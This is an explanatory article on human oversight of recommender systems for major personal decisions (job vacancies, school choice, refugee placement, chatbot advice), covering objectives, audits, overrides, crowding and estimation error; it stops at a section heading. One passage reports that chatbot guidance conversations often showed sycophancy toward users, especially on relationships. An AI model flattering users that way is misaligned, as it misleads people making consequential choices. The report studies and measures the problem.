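# Human oversight of recommender systems in consequential personal decisions

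## How recommendations enter major life decisions, and who can check them

A recommender system is software that scores a person's options and shows them the highest-scoring ones. Familiar systems recommend films, songs and products, while others suggest job vacancies to unemployed people or high schools to thirteen-year-olds. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude will also discuss a career move, an insurance plan or a medical treatment with anyone who asks. Human oversight of these systems means that people check the recommendations, change how the software produces them, or decline to follow them.

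Researchers initially had smaller decisions in mind for recommender systems. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, described them as tools for the "small- to medium-sized choices that people make every day", such as what to buy or read. Designers have since applied the same methods to consequential personal decisions, which are choices about one's own life that are rare, hard to reverse and large in their effects, whether the person makes them or an official or professional does so on the person's behalf. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) gives the examples of Naviance and Scoir, platforms that recommend universities based on a student's profile and historical data. Researchers have also worked on recommending a country to live in, a choice that *Recommender Systems for Sustainability* (2024)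 describes as high-involvement and often risky.

### From past cases to a short list

A warehouse clerk who has lost her job might sign up with a public employment service that has 20,000 vacancies and shows her ten of them on its website.

The software narrows 20,000 vacancies to ten in four steps. It starts with a record of who looked at which vacancy, who applied, and whom the employer hired. From that record it predicts an outcome for each vacancy if she were to pursue it, such as the probability that the employer would hire her. It then ranks the vacancies by that prediction and shows her the top ten. The predicted outcome is the system's objective, the measurable thing its designers built it to increase. Possible objectives include clicks, applications, hires and months employed, and each could give her a different ten vacancies.

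In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that computes a score *S(x, y)* for every vacancy, where *x* is what the service knows about the job seeker and *y* is what it knows about the vacancy. The system shows her the fraction *s* of vacancies with the highest scores. Here *s* is 10 in 20,000, or 0.05%. In their model, a recommender changes which vacancies she considers and may let her get through them faster. The first effect makes oversight difficult, because she can judge the ten vacancies she is shown but will probably never notice a better one that the system mistakenly ranked eleventh, unless she also searches by hand.

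### Types of recommender

Collaborative filtering predicts from the behaviour of other people. If users who clicked on the same vacancies as the clerk also chose a forklift job, that job rises on her list. Content-based filtering finds options that resemble those in the person's own history. Because the clerk has clicked on warehouse jobs, she gets more of them, which serves her poorly if she wants to leave warehouse work. Jameson and colleagues compare the first method to following other people's example and the second to relying on one's own experience. Both methods have little data to work with when a person has no history, a problem known as cold start. Collaborative filtering has the same problem with new vacancies.

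Rule-based systems (called "knowledge-based" or "constraint-based" in the technical literature) apply expert-written rules to the needs people state. If the clerk says that she cannot work nights and will travel at most forty minutes, the software removes vacancies that break those conditions. If no vacancy meets them all, it can suggest which one to relax. According to *A Constraint-based Recommender System via RDF Knowledge Graphs* (2023), this approach is typical for homes, cars and financial services because people buy them rarely and at high cost. *Sports Recommender Systems* (2023) compares the three approaches and marks only this one as suited to high-involvement items. It needs no large dataset and copes well with cold start, but experts in the field have to write the rules, according to *A Study on Enhancing User Engagement by Employing Gamified Recommender Systems* (2025). Officials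 can also read the rules, which is useful for oversight.

Services in use do not always fit one category. The French public employment service has one recommender that uses job seekers' stated criteria and another that uses machine learning to predict hires. Bied and colleagues compared the two in field experiments. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a model scores how well a CV matches a job advertisement, based on the text of both. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that the portal trained the model on candidates' positive and negative responses to earlier approaches from recruiters.

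Chatbots are a larger departure because they usually do not score a fixed list of options, and they have no records of how thousands of similar people fared. They run on large language models, software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. The user describes a situation and gets an answer that depends heavily on the description. Kiplinger's *Before You Act on Financial Advice From a Chatbot* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether to take $60,000 out of a retirement account for a new roof and windows. The right answer depends on the person's tax bracket, the type of account, and a rule that ties Medicare premiums to income two years earlier. The chatbot has none of this unless the user mentions it, and it might not prompt the user for the missing details as a decent rule-based system would.

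### What separates a job from a film

The most obvious difference is that people make major life decisions less often. Someone who watches three films a week gives a film service about 150 choices a year to learn from, and has as many chances to find out how far to trust it. A New York pupil applies to high school once, choosing from more than 900 programmes. According to Jameson and colleagues, people can choose by trial and error if they face the choice repeatedly or can switch after starting. High school admission and surgery largely fail both conditions.

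The results of major decisions also come late. A viewer knows within two hours whether a film was good, but a job may take a year to turn out badly, and a treatment may take even longer to show its full effects. By then few people will trace the outcome back to a ranking, and the system's operator may never hear of it. Jobindex, for example, does not find out whether the employer hired the candidates its recruiters contacted.

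Decisions that follow a recommendation also differ in how easily they can be undone. A viewer can switch off a film. A tenant who leaves a flat loses a deposit, has to move again, and may have to change a child's school a second time. Jobs fall somewhere in between, since people do quit, but they may have let another offer lapse in the meantime.

A viewer who is recommended a bad film loses an evening, and the company that suggested it may lose a subscriber, so it has a reason to improve. A bad job does far more harm to the clerk and her household, yet the service that recommended it loses little. The error can also harm people who only competed for the same place, because a vacancy usually takes one person and a school programme has a fixed number of seats. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, simulated what would happen if New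 York recommended every suitable high-performing programme to every eligible pupil in the middle schools it wanted to help. Although each recommendation was sound on its own, acceptance rates fell steeply as more pupils took the advice, even among those with at least a 99% predicted chance of an offer. The pupils with the fewest good programmes nearby lost most.

### Who receives the recommendation

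Recommendations reach major decisions in two settings, and it matters a good deal which one is in play.

In the professional setting, a professional receives the recommendation and decides for or about another person. A caseworker picks three of the clerk's ten vacancies for her to pursue. Officials in a Swiss trial received recommendations on where to place refugees. Jobindex recruiters used to search a database of over 180,000 CVs by hand. Since 2023, they have seen a list of recommended candidates before they start. They may work through the list or skip it, and they contact about 23 people per job on average. The candidates take no part in this process, and the recruiter's client is the employer.

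In the other setting, the person receives the recommendation and decides alone. For example, the clerk opens the website at home, a New York family reads a list of suggested schools and fills in the application, or a man types his symptoms into a chatbot.

A caseworker who sees hundreds of clients can notice that the system keeps sending people to an employer who sacks them after a month, but she does not live with the result. Someone deciding for herself has only her own case to judge from, though she knows it better than anybody. The two settings also overlap, because a person alone with a chatbot may be deciding whether to involve a professional at all. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 15% of US adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

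### How many people ask

Most recent figures concern chatbots, and most are American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, roughly a quarter used them daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Health is the best-measured subject. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% looked for information about treatments. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) put monthly use of AI for health information and advice at 29%, up from 17% two years before. On money, Kiplinger cites a commercial survey by J.D. Power in which 40% of respondents had sought AI help in managing their finances, which could include anything from budgeting to pension decisions.

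Counts of conversations give smaller numbers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance, in which users asked what they themselves should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* (2026) drew on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from Americans who volunteered to share them. About 10% of the conversations were mainly about health, and about another 4% dealt with the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Of the participants, 49% had at least one conversation that touched on health. OpenAI data reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) show 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week on health insurance,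 including claims and billing as well as plan comparisons.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, cite earlier surveys and usage data in which up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. This is consistent with Anthropic's lower figure of 6%, which is a share of conversations rather than users. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for work and once a month for advice is counted as an advice-seeker, even though few of their conversations are about advice. None of these figures measure how many decisions changed because of the advice. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts do not reveal whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

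### Three points at which people can step in

Suppose the third vacancy on the clerk's list is an early shift at a depot thirty kilometres away. The job seeker has no car, and no bus runs before six.

The clerk's caseworker notices the problem with the depot job and strikes it off her list. This is an override, a decision to set aside one recommendation and choose something else. It happens after the list appears and before anyone acts on it. It changes only this case, so the depot will still appear on other people's lists. Without a caseworker, the clerk can override the system herself by skipping the depot or ignoring all ten vacancies. Jameson and colleagues also allow for the chooser to keep part of the system's reasoning. For example, the clerk might conclude that depots are hiring and look for one nearer home.

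An audit is a check of a system's data, goal, outputs or results by someone other than the people relying on it. The auditor works from records, usually after many lists have gone out. In this case, the auditor might take every list the service sent last quarter to people without a car and count how many of the vacancies they could have reached on time. If they could have reached only six in ten, that is a fault no caseworker could have measured from her own cases. An audit can cover thousands of cases, but it changes nothing until somebody acts on the findings.

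The adjuster acts on them by changing the system's goal, inputs, limits or settings before the next lists go out. For example, she might add a limit on travel time by public transport, which removes the depot job from the list of everyone who lives too far away. Her mistakes affect people just as widely as her corrections. A man who could get a lift to the depot with his neighbour would have been glad of that job, but he no longer sees it.

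New York's school officials made such an adjustment by requiring that a pupil with a high predicted chance of an offer still have a high chance after many others had followed the same advice. To meet this condition, Chiang and colleagues capped the number of pupils to whom each programme would be recommended. They set the caps by simulating past admissions with different numbers of recommendations. In the trial that followed, 16.4% of the 444 pupils who received recommendations applied to a recommended programme, compared with 10.5% of the control group who applied to a programme they would have been recommended. No recommended programme rejected a pupil who had received recommendations. However, a trial of this size could hardly have caused much crowding even without caps, so the evidence for the caps comes mainly from the simulations.

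With chatbots, the company that runs the model often both checks and adjusts it, while the user can only override its advice. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. It then wrote training material aimed at relationship advice. In a stress test, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy on that topic, though Anthropic cannot say how much of the drop came from the new material.

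Writers on AI governance more often classify oversight by how closely a human supervises the machine. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes three roles. A human in command has final authority over the system and its objectives, a human in the loop corrects its outputs as they come, and a human on the loop monitors it and intervenes when something seems wrong. These roles correspond only loosely to adjusting, overriding and auditing. The paper's example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, a role that is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop. Classifying oversight by when a person acts and how many cases the action changes separates the types more clearly.

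People who can override a recommender system can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a caseworker with forty clients to see that day forwards all ten recommended vacancies unchecked, including an unsuitable one. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. The same caseworker would show it if, after that bad recommendation, she stopped opening the lists and went back to a noticeboard that serves her clients worse. Adherence, the share of recommendations that people follow, is not enough to diagnose either error, because a careless caseworker and a careful one with a very good system could both follow 95% of recommendations. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the recommendations turned out, including the ones the caseworker rejected.

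## Choosing and adjusting what the system aims for

Somebody chooses what the clerk's list should aim for before a caseworker can strike a vacancy off it, and that choice moves far more vacancies than the caseworker will. Bied and colleagues ranked the same 18,873 vacancies in two ways for 60,299 French job seekers in transport and logistics, the clerk's own sector. One ranking favoured jobs that fitted the preferences each person had given the employment service, and the other favoured jobs whose employer was likely to hire them. On average, the top job in the hiring ranking came 2,027th in the preference ranking, and the top job in the preference ranking came 4,403rd in the hiring ranking. A manager who switches the objective from preferences to hires therefore gives almost everybody a different list.

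Each objective also involves smaller choices. To measure how well a vacancy fits a person's wishes, the French service scores it from 0 to 1 on ten criteria and takes a weighted average, using weights it set itself. Occupation and skills get 0.332 each, distance 0.1, the wage 0.066, and the length and type of contract 0.003. Bied and colleagues also estimated the weights from behaviour, using data on which vacancies people in the sector applied to after clicking on them. In those data, distance mattered about as much as occupation. Only 869 people in the sample applied for anything, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but by using the official weights the service probably sends some people farther from home than they want to go.

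### What a vacancy is worth to a job seeker

A job website records clicks, applications and sometimes hires, so its designers usually train the software to predict one of these. Bied and colleagues asked how a service should rank jobs to leave the job seeker as well off as possible.

In their model, the clerk comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply to each. Applying costs her effort, and a rejection hurts. If she gets the job, she gains however much better it is than staying unemployed and searching on. A long shot therefore has to be a better job than a safe bet before it is worth an application. The least attractive job she would apply for has a utility of

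*U\** = *v* − *R* + (*k* + *R*)/*p*

where *v* is what continued searching is worth to her, *k* is the cost of applying, *R* is the cost of a rejection (all in the same units), and *p* is the chance that the employer hires her if she applies. For a job she is certain to get, *U\** is just *v* + *k*. For a job with a 2% chance, the last term is fifty times *k* + *R*. She applies whenever the job's utility, including an element of personal taste that the service cannot observe, is above *U\**.

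From this rule the researchers derive what it is worth to her to see a given vacancy. Up to a scale factor, the answer is

value = *p* × [−ln(1 − *a*)]

where *a* is the chance that she applies once she has seen it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is easier to read as *p* times *a* times the ratio −ln(1 − *a*)/*a*. Multiplying *p* by *a* gives the chance that showing her the vacancy ends in a hire. The ratio stands for how much she gains, on average, from getting a job that she chose to apply for. It is about 1 when *a* is tiny, 1.12 when *a* is 0.2 and 1.39 when *a* is 0.5, and it grows without limit as *a* approaches 1. The reason is that a job which few people like her apply for usually only just beats *U\** for those who do, whereas a job that nearly all of them apply for must beat it comfortably.

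Three invented vacancies serve as an example. A is a forklift job with a well-known supermarket, B is a night packing job with an employer who struggles to find staff, and C is a day job near her flat, a job many local people want.

| Vacancy | Chance she applies (*a*) | Chance of a hire if she applies (*p*) | Chance of a hire if she sees it (*p* × *a*) | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
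| A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.0060 | 0.0062 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.0055 | 0.0076 |

A system that ranks by predicted applications shows the jobs in the order C, A, B. It puts A above B because she is over three times as likely to apply to A, and ignores that B's employer is five times as likely to accept her application. A system that ranks by predicted hires gives B, C, A. It puts B narrowly ahead of C because it treats every hire as equally good, although she would much prefer C, which is around the corner. The model's order is C, B, A.

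Clicks are a poorer guide than either. She clicks before she has read the full terms or thought about her chances, so a click shows little more than that the title caught her eye. It is generally difficult to infer what would be good for people from what they do, which economists call the inversion problem. Software that predicts behaviour accurately can therefore still rank options badly.

The formula is practical partly because the service can learn the two predictions it needs, *a* and *p*, from records it already keeps. The service never has to ask the clerk how much she values anything.

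The model depends on some strong assumptions. The clerk knows her chance of getting each job when she decides whether to apply, and she judges correctly what the job would be like. Her unobserved tastes follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. (Other common curves change the size of the third factor but still make it rise with *a*.) A better list does not make her choosier. If it did, the benefit of the list would shrink but not turn into a loss. Jobs end at the same rate at every employer. The model leaves out employers' interests and the other people who want the same job.

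For oversight, the assumptions to worry about are probably those about her judgement and about how long jobs last. If an agency advertises regular hours and then delivers irregular ones, people will keep applying, so *a* and the agency's place on the list will stay high. An employer who sacks everyone after a month scores as well as one who keeps them for ten years. More data on applications and hires would not fix either problem, so somebody has to notice them and change what the system counts.

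### Two experiments by email

Bied and colleagues tested different objectives on job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. In March 2022 they emailed 102,314 people, of whom 18,947 took part in the survey. Each participant saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five rankings, which the researchers assigned at random. One ranking used the person's stated criteria, and another used hires predicted by a neural network trained on past hires. The other three combined these approaches. They kept the top quarter, half or three quarters of a pool of promising vacancies by predicted hires, then re-ranked those by stated criteria. Some participants in each group also saw star ratings for their first two vacancies, so the experiment had ten arms.

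With stated criteria alone, people clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies and applied to 0.45%. The half-and-half mixture raised clicks by 0.64 percentage points, and predicted hires alone raised them by 0.46. The difference between these two gains is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so it is thin evidence for the researchers' view that stated criteria and predicted hires both matter. On applications, the mixture was no better than predicted hires alone (gains of 0.065 and 0.073 points, neither clearly different from zero). The experiment does show fairly well that stated criteria alone make a poor list.

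The second experiment, in June 2023, was larger and gave clearer results. The researchers emailed 150,000 people, and 30,973 took part. This time they tested six rankings, including one that predicted applications and one that predicted hires using both predicted applications and stated criteria, which was their attempt to approximate the model's ideal ranking. In the table below, gains are in percentage points over the ranking by stated criteria, and the last column gives the average value of the recommended vacancies as a share of the highest value possible under the model.

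| What the ranking used | Gain in clicks | Gain in applications | Share of the model's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | – | – | 24% |
| Predicted hires (gradient boosting) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 61% |
| Predicted hires (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.09 | 63% |
| Improved hire prediction mixed with stated criteria | 1.14 | 0.22 | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 1.28 | 0.38 | 83% |
| Predicted hires, using applications and stated criteria | 1.17 | 0.29 | 91% |

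Changing what the system predicts made a much bigger difference than changing the machine-learning method. The systems in the second and third rows use different methods to predict the same thing, and they end up almost equally far from the optimum.

Bied and colleagues say that application rates under the last two rankings were about double the baseline. Their tables give two baselines, 0.148% and 0.310%, and only the higher one fits that claim. The gains in percentage points do not depend on which baseline is right.

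To calculate the last column, they used half of the participants to estimate *a* and *p* for each pairing of person and vacancy, then worked out which ten vacancies had the highest value for each person. In the other half, they compared those ten with the ten the person had actually received. They conclude that the gap between ranking by applications and the optimum is real but modest. Ranking by applications achieves 83% of the optimum, although a service with millions of users might still want the rest.

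The gap is modest partly because participants applied to fewer than one in a hundred of the vacancies they saw. When the chance of applying is 0.006, the third factor in the formula is 1.003, so a vacancy's value is almost exactly its chance of ending in a hire, and C could not have overtaken B as it did in the invented example. The jobs people did apply to were also reasonably attainable. An application to a vacancy from the applications ranking had an estimated 1.4% chance of success, against 1.9% for the best ranking and 0.4% for stated criteria. The researchers warn that the gap could be much wider where recommendations sway people more strongly, which may well be true of a persuasive chatbot or a caseworker who expects compliance.

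The percentages are best treated as rough because the researchers estimated *a* and *p* from the scores of the algorithms they were comparing. The scores of the two best systems were the strongest predictors, which gave those systems some advantage. There was only about one hire for every 10,000 recommendations, too few to check the result directly. Neither experiment included a group that received no list, so they can't show whether any of these rankings helped people find work sooner than searching unaided.

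### When good advice goes to everyone

The model leaves out the clerk's competition from other job seekers. Suppose B's employer wants one packer, and the service recommends the job to so many people that each applicant's chance falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Even if the clerk is as willing to apply as before, the value of seeing the vacancy drops to 0.0031, below A's 0.0045. Because of this congestion, recommending the best list to each person separately can produce bad results for the group. New York's caps on school recommendations were a response to the same problem. Bied and colleagues suggest a further processing step that spreads recommendations across vacancies, giving up some quality of match to reduce crowding, but they left it out of both experiments.

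Another French team accounted for crowding in the system's objective from the start. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with La Bonne Boîte, a website that the public employment service has run since 2015. The site predicts which firms will soon hire in a given occupation, whether or not they have advertised, and encourages job seekers to contact them. The trial covered about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. About 500,000 of the job seekers received emails recommending particular firms, and the other 300,000 formed a control group.

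The researchers chose the recommendations to maximise the expected number of jobs across the whole group. Their calculation sent more people to firms with higher predicted hiring. It took into account that firms are less keen on people from neighbouring occupations, and it assumed that each extra application to the same firm is worth less than the one before. It gave every pairing of job seeker and firm a probability, and a lottery with those probabilities decided who heard about which firm. A person's email might omit the best firm for them because enough other people had already been sent there.

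The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by only 1%, but few people acted on the advice. About 7% applied to a recommended firm, and the researchers estimate that the email caused only one percentage point of that. About one in 143 of the applications it prompted led to a job. Applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm on the site. People who applied within their own occupation did 1.5 times as well as those who applied in a neighbouring one, so a service that pushes people to broaden their search needs to be sure the other occupation is short of workers.

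To measure congestion, Behaghel and colleagues also randomly varied how many people they sent to each firm. Success rates seemed to fall as applications rose. But so few people applied that the number of applications varied little between firms, so the estimate is imprecise. The assumption about crowding that shaped half a million emails is therefore plausible but only weakly tested.

Stronger evidence comes from Denmark, where Altmann and colleagues studied a programme that told job seekers about vacancies in their own and related occupations. According to Behaghel and colleagues, the study found that the information substantially increased employment among those who received it. It also found considerable displacement when the programme covered most job seekers in a local labour market, meaning that some people found work at the expense of others.

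Displacement makes small trials look too good. If the clerk gets a job that would otherwise have gone to a man in the control group, her success and his failure both widen the gap between the groups, so the measured effect is larger than the real one. A manager who extends a promising pilot to the whole region could then find that much of the benefit has disappeared. The usual safeguard is to advise a larger share of people in some areas than in others, and to check what happens to those who get no advice.

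### Limits, places and forecasts

After a service chooses an objective, its staff can still change the recommendations by altering the conditions each one has to meet. The simplest condition is a hard limit, such as a maximum distance, but it can remove more than anyone intended. In their second experiment, Bied and colleagues included an extra group whose lists came from the French service's own score, which has strict exclusions. These left 15.4% of the group's job seekers with no vacancies and 49% with fewer than ten. A simplified version with the same weights and no exclusions always produced ten. Whether an empty list is worse than a list of unsuitable jobs depends on the person, but the officials who wrote the exclusions probably didn't want one person in seven to get no vacancies.

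Capacity is a more complicated limit, because a place given to one person is no longer available to the next. Annie MOORE, a tool for placing refugees in the United States, shows how staff can manage it. HIAS, one of the country's nine refugee resettlement agencies, began using the tool in 2017. Every week the government assigned HIAS a new group of families, and the agency chose a local partner organisation, called an affiliate, to receive each family. An affiliate could take only a fixed number of people a year, much as local quotas limit placement in Switzerland. The software predicted how many members of each family would find work if placed with each affiliate, and recommended the set of placements with the highest predicted total.

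The system's objective was employment 90 days after arrival. Ahani and Trapp (2021), in *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*, explain that this was the only measure of integration widely available in the United States. The government also used it to assess agencies. Dutch data on asylum seekers instead record jobs found within two years. A 90-day measure favours places where people find work quickly, whether or not the work lasts.

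At first, the software maximised the expected number of jobs for each week separately. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) found that this used up places at the best affiliates too early in the year. Imagine that one place is left in Town X and there is plenty of room in Town Y. A woman who arrives in March has a 50% chance of finding work in X and 45% in Y. A man who arrives in June will have a 60% chance in X and 30% in Y. If the software optimises only for March, it sends her to X and later has to send him to Y, so the expected number of jobs is 0.80. If it keeps the place in X for him, the expected number is 1.05.

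For each place, the improved version estimates how much employment later arrivals can be expected to lose if somebody takes it now. In the example, the expected loss for the last place in X is 0.30, because the man would have to go to Y instead. The software subtracts this from the woman's 0.50 in X and gets 0.20, which is less than the 0.45 she has in Y, so it recommends Y. Since nobody knows in practice who will arrive in June, the software simulates the rest of the year several times, drawing at random on families who arrived in the past six months, and averages the expected losses.

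Ahani and colleagues replayed HIAS's arrivals from 2014 to 2019 under both versions. In most years, the week-by-week version achieved around 90% of the employment possible with perfect foresight, which left 50 to 100 more refugees a year without work than necessary. The version with prices achieved 98% or 99%. The exception was 2018, when there were so many spare places that saving them made no difference. These results treat the software's own employment predictions as correct, so they are evidence that it allocates places well, but not that the refugees would have found those jobs.

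The prices depend on a forecast of how many refugees will arrive in the rest of the year, and staff may know things that are not in the data. HIAS set its affiliates' capacities at 110% of the number of refugees the government told it to expect, so by default the software assumed that arrivals would fill about 91% of the places. In 2017, after the new Trump administration had cut admissions, arrivals filled only 65%, and the software kept reserving good places for people who never came. HIAS had expected a worse climate since the election in November 2016 and had learned of concrete plans by January, but the official figures did not change until March. In the simulation, giving the software the revised figure raised employment from 95% to 97% of the optimum for that year. Using the agency's own estimate in January would presumably have raised it further. The developers added a screen where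 staff can enter their own estimate.

A forecast that is too low harms the refugees who arrive at the end of the year. The software's forecast for 2016 would have been about 3,770 refugees, but 4,150 came. In the simulation, the best places were already filled when the last 380 or so arrived, and their predicted employment dropped sharply. A staff member who enters the expected number of arrivals is deciding how to share risk between people who arrive in autumn and people who arrive the following summer, even though the number looks like a technical setting.

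Staff could also raise or lower an affiliate's capacity, using small arrows that Ahani and Trapp describe. They could drag a family from one affiliate to another, lock it there and run the calculation again. They could even lock in a placement that the software marked as unsuitable, for example because they knew that people at the affiliate spoke a language close enough to the family's own. Locking a move and rerunning the calculation goes further than overriding one family's placement, because the software may then place other families differently to make room.

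The original screen showed only each family's predicted employment, which could tempt staff to move a family to a popular affiliate for a tiny gain and leave someone else worse off six months later. The new version still showed that number, but it also subtracted the employment that later arrivals were expected to lose because the places were taken, and coloured each family's tile according to the result. Green meant a net gain, and red meant a net loss.

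### Who gets the good places

A system that maximises total employment gives the best places to the people who gain most from them, who may already have been doing well. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two groups of 50 refugees and two towns with 50 places each. The first group has a 90% chance of finding work in Town 1 and 70% in Town 2, while the second has a 20% chance in Town 1 and 10% in Town 2. Being in Town 1 therefore raises the first group's chances by 20 percentage points and the second group's by only 10. The highest total, 50 jobs, comes from sending the whole first group to Town 1 and the whole second group to Town 2, where five of them find work.

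A fairness rule sets a minimum that each group's average must reach, and the software then maximises total employment subject to that minimum. The researchers compare three rules. The first guarantees every group what it would get if officials placed people at random. In the example, this requires giving the second group half the places in Town 1, which gives it 7.5 expected jobs and lowers the total to 47.5. The second rule guarantees each group what it could achieve by making the best use of a proportional share of the places in every town. The result here is the same because the members of each group are identical, but this rule is more demanding when skills vary within a group. The third rule raises the employment rate of the worst-off group as far as possible. The second group then gets all the places in Town 1 and ten jobs, and the total falls to 45.

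The loss in employment was smaller in simulations with real data, which covered 1,175 refugees in the United States and 1,543 asylum seekers in the Netherlands in 2016. With no fairness rule, software similar to the deployed tools achieved 98% or 99% of the highest possible employment. With a rule, it achieved between 95% and 99%, depending on the rule and on how the researchers defined the groups. Random placement achieved 67% in the American data and 46% in the Dutch, so an agency could adopt even the rule that lowered employment most and keep nearly all of the software's benefit. The loss is probably small because many people have similar prospects in similar places. Swapping two of them hardly changes total employment but can change a group's average a good deal. Like the HIAS simulations, these assume that the employment predictions are right. If the software misjudges a group's prospects,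 that group's actual employment could fall below its minimum even when its predicted employment meets it.

Group size also matters. The American data had 26 countries of origin, one of which had only one refugee. Freund and colleagues found that their simpler method, which gives extra weight to groups at risk of missing their minimum, worked for large groups but could fail for small ones. A second method protects small groups by holding back some places in each town, which reduces total employment by at most one further percentage point. Neither method can handle a person who belongs to two groups at once, such as an older refugee with little schooling.

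Under this arrangement, the agency's leadership chooses the groups and the rule, and case workers still receive a recommended location. The Dutch reception agency's director of projects, quoted by Freund and colleagues, called fairness an "absolute necessity" for his organisation and said the difficulty was turning it into "concrete programmable choices". Once managers have made those choices, the system may recommend a family's second-best town because of a price, a forecast or a fairness rule. The case worker needs to know which it was to judge whether moving the family would correct a mistake or take a place the agency meant for someone else.

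## Errors that come from too few similar cases

Placement software such as Annie MOORE can predict a refugee's chance of finding work in a town only from what happened to similar people who went there earlier. If only a handful did, the prediction partly reflects luck, and software that picks the town with the highest prediction will tend to pick one whose prediction is too high by chance. Better objectives, prices and fairness rules do not correct this error, because they all rely on the same predictions.

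### Cold start and the shrinking pool

A film service overcomes cold start, the lack of data about a new user, after a subscriber's first few evenings. People make major decisions so rarely that almost everyone is a new user when they face one. A refugee, for example, usually has no work record in the host country.

Designers rely on what a person has in common with others, such as age, schooling or language. Each added characteristic makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer people to compare with. For example, an agency with records of 78,000 past arrivals might have to choose among 26 regions for a woman in her early fifties who speaks some French. If half of the past arrivals were women, that leaves 39,000. If one in ten of those women was in her early fifties, that leaves 3,900, and if one in six of these spoke some French, that leaves 650. Spread evenly across the regions, that is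 25 similar cases in each. If the agency also matches on a nursing qualification that one in five of them shares, each region has only five.

Real datasets can also have very few records for some groups. In *CTRL Your Shift*, a paper on making predictions from many small datasets, Jain, Bansak and colleagues (2025) divided 47,865 patient records by race, gender and age band. The largest of the 28 groups had 6,453 records and the smallest had 76. The researchers dropped groups with fewer than 40 records as too small for reliable predictions. A public service can't leave out the people in such groups, because they still need a school, a job or a place to live.

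Most software uses far more of the data than a count of exact matches does. A typical model estimates the effect of speaking French from everyone who speaks it, then adds the effects of age and sex. But to choose a region for this woman, the model also has to predict whether French helps more in one region than in another, and it can estimate that only from the French speakers who went to each region.

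New options also have too few past cases. If a town starts accepting refugees this year, the software has no past cases there, and its designers have to decide whether to guess from results in other towns or leave the new town out of the recommendations.

### How the luckiest region comes out on top

Now assume that the choice of region makes no difference to the woman's prospects, and that 30% of women like her find work wherever they go. The agency does not know this. It has 25 past cases per region, and the recorded rates will differ from 30% by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error,

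√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

where *q* is the true rate and *n* is the number of past cases. With *q* = 0.3 and *n* = 25, this is √(0.21/25) = 0.092, or about 9 percentage points.

The software picks the region with the highest recorded rate. The largest of 26 such chance errors is, on average, about twice the standard error, so the top region's recorded rate is about 48%. That means 12 of its 25 women found work, when seven or eight would be typical. The software reports a gain of 18 points over the average region, all of it due to chance. With 2,500 past cases per region, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the false gain to about 2 points.

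Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Each region's recorded rate is right on average, and the exaggeration comes entirely from choosing the highest one. Ben-Haim gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The option the software chose has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best one. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero.

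The exaggeration grows with the number of options, though at a slowing rate. Smith and Winkler calculated that it averages 0.85 standard errors with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. For the top vacancy out of 20,000, it would be about four if the vacancies were equally good and the errors independent. Real differences between the options reduce the exaggeration, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler's original figures overstated this reduction, and they published a correction in 2007. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the exaggeration is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22 as first published, and the chosen option is the best one only 73% of the time. In the regional example, this would mean an exaggeration of about five percentage points even with true job rates as far apart as 21%, 30% and 39%.

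If all 26 regions are equally good, the woman loses nothing by going to the one whose estimate is highest by chance, unless she gives up something real to go there. Perhaps her sister lives in a region with an estimate of 30%. A case worker who would like to place her near her sister sees an apparent drop in her chance of work from 48% to 30%, and will probably leave her where the software put her, even though the move would not have reduced her real chances.

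Small regions are especially likely to mislead. If half of the regions have 25 past cases and the other half have 2,500, the regions at the top and bottom of the list will nearly always be small ones.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

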